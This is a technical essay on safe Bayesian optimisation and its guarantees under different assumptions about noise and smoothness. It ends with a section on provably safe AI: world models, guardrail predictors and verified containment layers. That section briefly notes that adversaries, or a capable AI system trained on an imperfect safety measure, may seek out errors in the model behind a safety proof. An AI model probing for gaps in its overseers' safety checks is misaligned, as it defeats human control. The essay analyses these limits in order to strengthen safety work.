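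As with LoSBO, this method can handle normal noise in a run of fixed length. With a limit of 0.36 on each error, which suits 30 flights at R = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first reading certifies gains within 0.63. The disadvantage appears later in the run. If each error is at most E, then W² = nE², and after n flights at one gain the half-width is about √(E² − s²), where s is the standard deviation of the readings. With uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the half-width never falls much below 0.08, whereas the sub-Gaussian band keeps shrinking.

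Limiting each error separately is better in that case. After nine flights, the largest reading minus E is on average only 0.02 below the true score, as in LoSBO. Paul Scharnhorst and colleagues had already solved the optimisation problem for separate limits. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of limit, as well as functions with several outputs. With separate limits, each reading has its own λ in the formula. If a standard search stops early, the band it returns is still valid, though wider. Any point where the slope is zero is the best.

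The 2026 paper tests the method on a simulated quadrotor in wind, where the limit on the error depends on the wind's direction. Solving the full problem took 0.66 seconds on average with 100 measurements and about 300 seconds with 1,000. Computing a closed-form band took 0.01 seconds with 100 measurements, but the band was much wider. The computing time hardly matters for a drone with 30 flights.

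None of these steps uses independence or any other probabilistic assumption. The errors may all have the same sign, depend on each other or on the setting, or come from an opponent who knows f, as long as they stay within the limit. The algorithm may also choose its flights in any way. The 2025 theorem requires that no setting appear twice, because it treats the noise as a function of the setting. The 2026 version drops this requirement by giving each reading its own error.

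The norm bound is still necessary, because readings alone put no limit on f at an untried setting unless f is built from a known, finite list of features. If B is too small, the optimisation returns the tightest band for a set of functions that excludes f.

Some bands combine a bound on the noise with probabilistic reasoning. Robert Reed, Luca Laurenti and Morteza Lahijanian published such bands in 2025 for certifying the safety of systems. Teutsch and colleagues object that these bands hold only at one chosen setting at a time, while a certificate for a set of gains needs bands that hold over the whole range at once.

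### A budget for tampering

An opponent may also corrupt a few readings heavily while the rest carry ordinary noise. Suppose the total size of all the corruptions in a run is at most C. A corruption cᵢ changes the prediction by wᵢcᵢ, so all of them together change it by at most C times the length of the weight vector. The identity from the first proof limits that length to σ(x)/√λ. The band therefore remains valid if the engineer raises the multiplier from β to

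β + C/√λ.

Ilija Bogunovic, Andreas Krause and Jonathan Scarlett introduced this enlargement for GP bandits in 2020. With λ = 0.01, a budget of C = 0.5 adds 5 to the multiplier. In the first example, this lowers the bottom of the band after one flight from 0.99 to 0.49 and the certified distance from 0.49 to 0.25.

For a certificate, the engineer can get a narrower band by using the prediction's weights, because corruptions with total size C can't change the prediction by more than C times the largest weight. In the example with nine good readings and one of 10, the corruption is 9.7 and the largest weight is 0.1, so this calculation widens the band by 0.97. The enlarged multiplier widens it by 3.1, which makes the band useless. Using the weights puts the lower end of the band at 0.13, the same as with ten good readings.

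The 2020 paper and its successors are about regret. In 2022, the same three researchers and Zihan Li reduced the corruption term in the regret bound from about C√(γT) to Cγ^(3/2), using an algorithm that eliminates settings in phases. Such algorithms can also handle an unknown C, because they have time to recover from misleading readings. SafeOpt, however, needs a valid C before the first flight, and normal readings can't confirm one because an opponent may wait to corrupt later ones.

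The table lists the main options. All of them also require the right kernel k and a valid B.

| Noise premise | What else the engineer must know | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | R | Safety with probability 1 − δ | The log det term in β |
| Finite variance, truncated readings (Chowdhury and Gopalan) | A limit on the average squared reading | A band with probability 1 − δ, so far used only for regret | β grows like t^(1/4), and the band is far too wide for short runs |
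| Finite variance, settings fixed in advance (Teutsch and colleagues) | A limit on the variance | A band with probability 1 − δ, but not for SafeOpt's choices | The noise part grows with the square root of the number of grid points |
| Any distribution that a computer can sample (*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*) | The distribution | Safety with a stated probability, once the proof counts all rounds | The band never becomes narrower than the sampled limit |
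| Total energy at most W² (Lahr and colleagues, 2025) | W | The band always contains f | Little gain from repeated flights |
| Each error at most E (Lahr and colleagues, 2026) | E | The band always contains f | An optimisation for every setting |
| Sub-Gaussian, plus corruption of total size C | R and C | A band with probability 1 − δ | β grows by C/√λ |

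## What can be guaranteed with no smoothness bound at all?

Every band described so far relies on some limit on f, such as a norm bound, and if that limit is wrong, the certificate doesn't limit the number of unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) limits that number without assuming anything about f, but it allows some unsafe trials. The engineer chooses a rate α, and the share of unsafe trials in the whole run stays at or below α. The method adapts online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows prediction intervals according to how often earlier ones were wrong.

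### A budget of unsafe trials

Suppose first that every reading is exact. The algorithm fits a GP and certifies a setting if the lower end of that setting's own band is at least h. The seeds always stay certified. The multiplier β depends on a running score v, which starts at some v₁ below 1. After trial t,

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + η(eₜ − a),

where eₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and η is a step size. The number a is a little below α. For a run of T trials,

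a = ( Tα − 1 − (1 − v₁)/η ) / (T − 1).

The next multiplier is β = Φ⁻¹((1 + v)/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution and any v below 0 is treated as 0. For example, v = 0 gives β = 0, and v = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. Once v reaches 1, β is infinite and only the seeds remain certified.

For a drone with 30 flights, let α = 0.1, η = 2 and v₁ = 0. Then a is 0.052, so a safe flight lowers v by 0.10 and an unsafe one raises it by 1.90. Suppose the third flight is unsafe and the others are safe.

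| Flight | v before the flight | β | What the algorithm may fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Any gain with a predicted score of at least h |
| 3 | −0.21 | 0 | The same (this flight is unsafe) |
| 4 | 1.69 | infinite | Seeds only, up to flight 10 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 2.11 | Gains that pass with this band |
| 12 | 0.86 | 1.48 | Gains that pass with this band |
| 21 | −0.07 | 0 | Any gain with a predicted score of at least h |

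With β = 0 and a squared-exponential kernel, a single reading of 1.5 at gain 0 gives a positive prediction at every gain, so if h = 0 the first flight beyond the seed can be at any gain in the range. An engineer who wants a more cautious start can set v₁ = 0.95.

The theorem guarantees that, with exact readings and a truly safe seed set, at most a fraction α of the T trials are unsafe. This holds in every run and for every f, however badly the GP describes it. An unsafe trial can happen only while v is below 1, so v always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). Since v also equals v₁ + η × (number of unsafe trials − a × number of trials), the number of unsafe trials is less than αT. In the example αT is 3, so the drone has at most two unsafe flights.

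This proof uses no property of the GP. An algorithm that tested random gains in flight until its second unsafe flight, and then flew only the seed, would satisfy the same guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that the algorithm has learned where f is safe. The GP and the gradual rule for β affect how well the run uses its budget.

### Why the rate can't be zero

The theorem is stated for every α > 0, but its proof requires a ≥ 0, so Tα must be at least 1 + (1 − v₁)/η. With the values above, α must be at least 0.05. A target of 0.01 would allow no unsafe flights in 30, since 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, but the first flight beyond the seed may be unsafe.

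Suppose an algorithm guarantees, for every function f, that with probability at least 1 − δ a run has no unsafe trial. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, it must stay at the seeds for the whole run, even when f is safe everywhere. To see why, let g be a function that has the same scores as f at the seeds but is unsafe everywhere else. Until the algorithm leaves the seeds, its readings have the same distribution under f and g, noisy or not, so it leaves with the same probability under both. Leaving is an unsafe trial under g, so that probability is at most δ.

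### What noise changes

When readings are noisy, the engineer no longer knows which flights were unsafe, so counting them requires an assumption about the noise. Zhang and colleagues assume that errors are independent across trials and that the engineer knows an upper bound on the probability of an error above any given size. As with LoSBO, only errors that make a reading too high matter. The algorithm counts a trial as unsafe if its reading is below h + ω, where ω is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every error in the run is below ω. The share of unsafe trials is then guaranteed to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

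For 30 flights, δ = 0.1 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, ω is 0.27. For t-distributed noise with three degrees of freedom and scale 0.1, it is 0.66, so heavy tails weaken this guarantee less than they weaken most of the confidence bands. If the engineer doesn't know the noise distribution, she can estimate its tail from noise samples, but the estimate has to be accurate to within about 0.0035. Reaching that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence takes around 120,000 samples by the paper's inequality.

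The method fails if the sensor reads too high, because the algorithm then records flights as safe and keeps β at 0. A seed with little margin causes false alarms. If the seed's true score is only 0.2 above h, the algorithm counts about three quarters of the flights there as unsafe under normal noise. Once it has retreated to that seed, v keeps rising and the run never leaves it. The printed proof does not account for these false alarms, since it assumes that a retreat to the seeds stops the count. The theorem still holds if one counts only up to the last flight that was really unsafe, because v was still below 1 just before it.

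### How it compares with SafeOpt in tests

Zhang and colleagues ran SafeOpt and their own method on a function of norm 1.69, with exact safety readings and a GP whose length scale was three times too long. They allowed their method a 30 per cent rate of unsafe trials over 50 trials. It stayed below that rate throughout, while SafeOpt exceeded it for a large part of the run. Their method also reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible score by trial 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5 per cent by trial 25. With the right kernel and a valid B, SafeOpt ran no unsafe trials, and the two algorithms found almost equally good settings.

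They also tested film recommendations, counting a film as unsafe if the user rates it below 4 out of 5. Nobody can know the norm of a user's preferences, so they gave SafeOpt a guess of B = 3, and it recommended unsafe films although its target rate is zero. The new method kept the rate of unsafe recommendations within each target they set. On a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, SafeOpt met the safety requirement only when the noise was large, because more noise widens its confidence band.

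### Priors learned from similar machines

An engineer who can't accept any planned failures may have records from other machines that can help choose the GP prior. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) do this while keeping SafeOpt's kind of safe set. They assume that the earlier safety functions are representative of the new one, for example because all are independent draws from the same process.

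1. For each earlier task, they fit a GP to the first t readings and check how many of the later readings fall inside its bands, at 20 confidence levels from 80 to 100 per cent. They repeat this for every t.
2. They accept a length scale and a kernel height only if the bands catch at least the stated share of readings in every one of these checks. Among the accepted pairs, they take the one with the smallest average σ.
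3. They then train a neural network to supply a more detailed prior mean and kernel. The training pulls it towards the simple GP from step 2 wherever the old data are sparse.

In a simulation of a high-precision positioning robot with three gains, the records covered 20 earlier tasks with 400 readings each. On the new tasks, the learned priors led to good settings much faster than the simple GP, and no run tried an unsafe setting. There were at least four new tasks with five runs each, so the lack of unsafe settings is only weak evidence of safety, like the drone's 30 flights.

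The number of earlier machines also limits how low a risk the engineer can guarantee from such data. Suppose she works out the smallest safe multiplier for each of 20 machines and uses the largest. If the new machine is exchangeable with them, meaning that no ordering of the 21 is more likely than another, it needs a larger multiplier with probability 1/21, or about 5 per cent. To reach 1 per cent she needs 99 earlier machines. As with the Bayesian band, the risk is an average over machines and may fall entirely on the unusual ones.

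Rothfuss and colleagues took their data from earlier safe runs, which is realistic, but such data can't show whether a kernel fails just beyond the safe region. Those earlier runs also needed cautious kernels chosen by hand. Rothfuss and colleagues prove no safety theorem, and they acknowledge that the method may fail if there is little data or the new task is systematically different.

Li et al. (2025), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, use data from a related task to explore several separate safe regions. They also analyse why an algorithm with data only from its own task can't handle a gap between those regions.

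### Multipliers calibrated on held-out data

Offline conformal prediction needs only one machine, but *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that it requires a calibration set from the same distribution as the future data. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) applies this idea to the GP's band by fitting the prediction μ to part of the data and holding out the rest.

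Suppose the engineer has 99 held-out readings and wants an upper limit that 95 per cent of new readings will stay within. She divides each held-out error y − μ by σ, sorts the 99 ratios and uses the 95th smallest as the multiplier for σ. By the same ranking argument as for the 21 machines, a new reading from the same distribution stays within the limit 95 per cent of the time, even without a norm bound or the correct kernel. In general, the theorem puts the coverage within 1/(N + 1) of the target for N held-out readings.

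Capone and colleagues also tune a separate length scale for σ to narrow the band. On a housing data set, their 95 per cent intervals had an average width of 0.76, against 1.4 for methods that only rescale σ and 7.4 for the uncalibrated GP. But they tune this length scale on the same held-out readings that set the multiplier. Their proof works for a length scale fixed beforehand, and their extension of it to a tuned one does not follow. The error is probably small with few parameters and many readings, and tuning the length scale and setting the multiplier on separate shares of the held-out data would remove it.

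Two other limits matter more for safety. The coverage is marginal, as *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) says of conformal methods generally, so it averages over the held-out data as well as the next reading. With 99 held-out readings and a target miss rate of 1 per cent, about one calibration set in seven gives a true miss rate above 2 per cent. Coverage also averages over settings. SafeOpt deliberately picks settings at the edge of the safe set, where it has few readings, so its next flight doesn't come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A band can have the right coverage on average and be wrong at most of the settings SafeOpt picks. Capone and colleagues used their bands to choose trials on two standard test functions, without a safety constraint, but say their guarantee doesn't apply there.

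### Newer conformal methods

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) extends these ideas to cases where "safe" means not much worse than current practice. It considers a drug trial in which a new treatment must not do much worse than standard care would have done for the same patient, an outcome nobody observes. The method computes an upper limit on that outcome from held-out records of standard care, and the online rule counts a treatment as unsafe if its outcome falls too far below the limit. The rule still requires no assumption about f. The upper limit requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, or weights that correct for a known difference, such as an older population at a second hospital. The paper's example tolerates violations for 1 per cent of patients. By the condition on Tα, with η = 2 and v₁ = 0, such a trial needs at least 150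 patients.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy, a rule that chooses actions at random with known probabilities. The user already knows this policy is safe and wants to replace it with a better but untested one. If the new policy is never more than ten times as likely as the old one to take any given action, its risk is at most ten times the old risk, as long as the environment hasn't changed. Their method uses data from the safe policy to find the largest ratio that keeps expected harm below α, then blends the two policies to stay within that ratio. They tested it on medical question answering and on the design of biological molecules, where a moderate limit on risk improved the search because it wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules.

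A cap on this ratio also rules out any action that the safe policy never takes. A drone that has always flown with one pair of gains could not try another pair. The method suits systems whose current behaviour varies, such as a language model that gives different answers to the same question.

### Choosing between the guarantees

| Method | Premise in place of, or about, smoothness | What it promises |
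|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Correct kernel and norm bound B | No unsafe trial, with probability 1 − δ |
| Online conformal rule | None, but a truthful safety reading | At most αT unsafe trials |
| Learned priors | Representative earlier tasks | No theorem, and no violations in tests |
| Calibrated multipliers | Future readings from the same distribution as the held-out ones | Correct coverage on average, but not for settings the algorithm picks |
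| Conformal policy control | A known safe policy and an unchanging environment | Expected harm of at most α |

If a thousand engineers ran SafeOpt with valid premises and δ = 0.01, at most about ten would see an unsafe flight. If they instead used the conformal rule with α = 0.1 and 30 flights, all of them might see two. If the norm bound B is false, any number of the SafeOpt engineers could see an unsafe flight, while the conformal figure stays the same.

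The conformal rule therefore suits work in which a bad trial does little harm and testing can continue, such as recommendations, laboratory screening or tuning a robot in a simulator. It limits how many trials fail but not how badly they fail, so it is unsuitable for an implanted stimulator or a drone that a single crash would destroy. For those, the engineer needs an assumption about f that she has reason to believe. Learned priors suit a manufacturer that tunes many similar machines. Calibrated multipliers are appropriate for predictions at settings that someone else chooses, for example in a fixed production schedule.

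Where some failures are tolerable, an engineer can have both guarantees by using the larger of the theorem's multiplier and the conformal one in each round, and certifying each gain by its current band. SafeOpt's guarantee then holds if B is right, and the bound on the failure count holds even if B is wrong, because its proof requires only that the algorithm return to the seeds whenever v reaches 1. But the combination explores no faster than SafeOpt, so a very cautious B will still stop it at the seed.

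## What do these certificates show about proofs of safety for AI systems?

SafeOpt's theorem is a conditional statement: if the premises are true, the chance of an unsafe trial is at most δ. An engineer who has to decide whether to fly needs the chance without the "if". Let q be the probability that at least one premise is false. Then

P(harm) = (1 − q) · P(harm | premises true) + q · P(harm | premises false) ≤ δ + q.

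If δ = 0.01 and the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her B is too small, her risk may be as high as 11 per cent. Lowering δ to 0.0001, which in an earlier example widened the band by less than one per cent, would reduce this limit only to 10.01 per cent. If she then quoted δ as her risk, the figure would be about a thousandth of what she can justify.

The limit is crude, because a false premise does not always lead to harm. In the simulations with a B four times too small, the worst function had an unsafe trial in 13 per cent of runs. If that rate applied to her drone, the total would be about 2.2 per cent. But the rate depends on f and on how wrong B is, and she doesn't know either of these.

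She has to judge q herself, because no theorem gives it and data cannot confirm a smoothness bound. A track record would help in principle, but she would need about 300 cases without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, as when testing a guessed multiplier. Each case would have to be a similar project in which someone later found the true norm. Small doubts also add up, so a 2 per cent doubt about each of the kernel, B, L, R and the seed set allows a q of up to 10 per cent.

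### How current papers state the premise

Safe reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to control a system over time, needs similar assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from a prior model of the system, such as a simulator, and assumes "a known bound B > 0 on the RKHS norm" of the difference between that model and the real system. The paper justifies this on the grounds that safety is "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge.

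The paper also assumes that some starting policy is safe, with a margin, for every system that differs from the prior model by at most B√k(z, z) in each state variable, where z is a state-action pair. A larger B is more likely to be a valid bound, but it makes this assumption harder to meet. Doubling B doubles the model error under which the starting policy must stay safe, and if B is large enough, no policy does.

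Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of a safe backup controller in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*. When their model is too uncertain to certify any control input, the algorithm tries the most promising one and learns from the result. They prove that it regains a certificate before the system leaves the safe region. They still assume an RKHS norm "bounded by a known positive scalar", and write that this "hinges on choosing the kernels correctly". For poorly understood systems they mention universal kernels, but a universal kernel does not guarantee that f has a finite RKHS norm.

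Some papers assume the conclusion of the confidence theorem instead of its premises. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025), whose guarantee concerns regret, not safety, assumes that its learned model is "an all-time well-calibrated statistical model". This means that, with probability 1 − δ, the band contains the true function everywhere and in every round. For a GP, this follows from a norm bound. For neural networks, the paper refers to recalibration methods.

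Tonini and colleagues also assume that the unknown part of their system lies inside the GP band. When they compared kernels, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the truth only about 34 per cent of the time with the squared-exponential family and 74.5 per cent of the time with a Matérn kernel. With such kernels, bands based on their reported multipliers of 2.5 to 2.8 standard deviations can hardly have contained the truth everywhere.

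A safe starting point is the easiest of these premises to defend. Baumann and colleagues note that a robot arm that barely moves will not hit an obstacle, so its settings can serve as the starting point even though they do nothing useful.

### The programme for provably safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence that provably meets requirements people specify. An AI system would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, so nobody would need to understand how it works inside. They hold that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

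Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide such a guarantee into three parts. SafeOpt has a counterpart to each.

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system affects its surroundings | Every f with norm at most B under the kernel k, plus sub-Gaussian noise |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | f(x) ≥ h at every trial |
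| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it does not | The confidence theorem and the induction over rounds |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. SafeOpt's theorem would reach level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. The grade does not assess B, the assumed bound on the RKHS norm, because B belongs to the world model.

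Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, has worked with others on a version that does not depend on a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. Its safety bound uses the same inequality as the gambler's argument:

1. Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior probability p. If the data come from that theory, the reciprocal of its updated probability never grows on average.
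2. By Ville's inequality, the updated probability of the true theory therefore stays above δp forever, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. An overseer who keeps every theory with a probability above some α smaller than δp thus keeps the true one. The highest chance of harm that any kept theory gives to an action is then a valid upper limit on the real chance.

With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the overseer must keep every theory whose probability exceeds about 0.00001, and there may be nearly 100,000 of them. A single pessimistic theory among them can block an action, much as a conservative choice of B keeps SafeOpt from exploring beyond its seed set. The guarantee now assumes that the true theory is on the list with prior probability at least p, instead of assuming that the norm is at most B. If the true theory is missing, p is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

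*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a predictor of this kind as a guardrail that rejects another AI system's actions when the estimated probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) specifies one such rule, which withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold amount or more. If the risk is 0.1 per cent without the prediction, a threshold of 0.7 allows it to rise to about 0.2 per cent. This rule also depends on the overseers' judgement, because they have to set the threshold low enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

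### The objection to the world model

Critics of safety proofs mostly accept the logic but doubt the world model. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal property checking on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The method rules out design errors for every permitted input, but it does not cover a defective transistor, the Martian atmosphere or the landing itself.

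The gap is wider in biology. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In 2022, a leading whole-cell model simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells and an infection lasts for days. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, calls the task "wildly past the state of the art". The speaker supports formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

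Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. To check that, the buyer would have to inspect its circuits and software, and inspect them again after every change.

An older objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions that matter, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is persuasive for physics, but most of the uncertainty is about how cells, people and economies behave.

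A good predictor isn't necessarily a safe world model. Yu (2026) wrote in *Towards Safe World Models*, a literature review citing 163 works, that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. An overseer who allows only proven behaviours will therefore reject some harmless ones, as SafeOpt does, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Developers can aim for designs that are easy to verify. The theorem does not address whether the world model is right.

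### The replies

One reply is to make the world model deliberately cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours instead of one prediction, and checking the specification against every behaviour in the set. SafeOpt does the same with all functions of norm at most B, and in both cases too large a set can prevent progress. A model in which a pedestrian may do anything physically possible would stop a self-driving car from moving at all, just as doubling B left 68 per cent of simulated SafeOpt runs stuck at the seed.

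Using several models can lower q without making any of them more cautious. Suppose an engineer computes a band under each of three kernels, each with its own B, and certifies a gain only if all three allow it. She is protected if at least one is right. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, q falls to 0.1 per cent. But if she chose all three from the same safe flights, they may all be wrong together, and q could still be 10 per cent.

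Dalrymple and colleagues also count model error step by step. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, ε = 0.001 guarantees only 37 per cent, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula suits errors that can arise at any step, such as a pedestrian doing something the model excludes, better than it suits a bad norm bound. If B is too small, it is wrong from the first flight, and a shorter run doesn't make it more likely to be valid.

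Developers can also monitor the system and hand control to a backup when observations contradict the world model. A self-driving car can't just switch off in traffic, so the backup needs its own, smaller specification that rests on weaker assumptions. Monitoring works only if the warning comes before the harm, and safe exploration can't ensure this when the RKHS norm bound B is too small. Capone and colleagues make sure there is enough time by also assuming a known limit on how fast the system's state can change.

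*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is so far a research agenda. It proposes agents that refine a predictive model together with a formal abstraction of it, so that they can "detect, quantify, and correct deviations" from what their designers intended. An error measured only in situations an agent has visited may be too low for new situations, just as a Lipschitz constant estimated from past flights may be too low for new flights.

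The most successful reply may be to choose narrower problems. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. *Containment Verification* (2026) verifies the software layer through which an AI agent acts, where each action is a request in a fixed format. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's goals are, provided that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through this layer. It does not cover deception, manipulation or untruth, because these depend on what the agent's words mean, and it leaves out timing, side channels and hardware. Its main advantage, like LoSBO's, is that it needs fewer premises.

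Funding has moved in this direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, had set up a programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI systems had advanced so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity as the area for demonstrating the tools' value. Verification in that area mostly concerns code, so the world model can be much smaller than a model of human biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

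Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more general answer, that every approach to safety, including testing, depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A million miles of safe driving is evidence about the next million only if other drivers keep behaving as before, and they may become more aggressive around cars that always yield. Premises are indeed unavoidable, but that doesn't show that q is small.

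They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that people could use such models. The accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can audit. An AI system with a poor model could also cause great harm by accident.

Explicit premises help a regulator. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. If such a law required only a failure probability δ, a developer could comply with a proof about the wrong model. So the law would also have to make developers list their premises and give evidence for each, as builders of other safety-critical systems already do.

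### What a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

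- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

Machines did nearly all of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate checker over 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. People still had to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which Rubinstein explains separately from the machine checks.

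The same tools, such as Lean, could remove mathematical errors from safety certificates. Trying to prove the confidence theorem in Lean would have exposed the missing factor 1/√λ in the 2021 multiplier. It would also have exposed the flaw in the proof that lets an estimate of B fall in every round without accounting for the number of rounds. A similar check would flag the theorem by Capone and colleagues, which as printed requires the interval between samples to exceed a limit, although their explanation calls for frequent sampling.

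However, "the norm of f is at most B" would remain in the theorem as a hypothesis. Lean can list every axiom on which a proof depends, but it can't test whether a particular drone satisfies a hypothesis. Even when its statement and proof are correct, a safety theorem always has a premise about the world, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has none because it is about numbers, which mathematicians define exactly.

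In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal guarantees required a lot of specialised labour even for fairly simple software properties, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI systems can now produce and check very long proofs. This greatly reduces the labour of verification and makes mathematical mistakes rarer, which leaves the world model and the specification as the main sources of doubt.

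### Where the comparison is weak

SafeOpt's specification is one inequality about one number that a sensor provides after each flight, but the team that tuned the drone initially chose the wrong number. Specifying safety for an AI system is far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on facts about that person's life, and the effect may appear months later or never come to light. An overseer would then have no reading y to update a model with. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, people define the harmful events in ordinary language, and the predictor considers several interpretations so that the guardrail can act on a cautious one.

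A kernel also needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs have similar outcomes. Controller gains that differ by 0.01 usually give similar flights, but two requests to an AI system that differ by one word can have very different consequences. Nobody has a kernel or Lipschitz constant that describes how harm varies across all the actions an AI system can take.

A drone does not look for the places where its model is wrong, but people who want harmful output from an AI system do look for errors in the model behind its safety proof. A capable system may do so too, if its developers have trained it to score well on an imperfect measure of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the formula at the start of this section, P(harm | premises false) was 13 per cent for a drone whose f did not depend on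 the certificate. It could be close to 100 per cent if an opponent searches for cases where the premises are false.

The comparison is too pessimistic for some properties of software, though. A developer can read every line of the program that limits what an AI agent may do, and a computer can check a proof about that program, whereas an engineer can't look up the norm of a drone's safety score. The premise that no action bypasses the program is still an assumption about the world, but inspectors can test it by tracing the agent's connections one by one.
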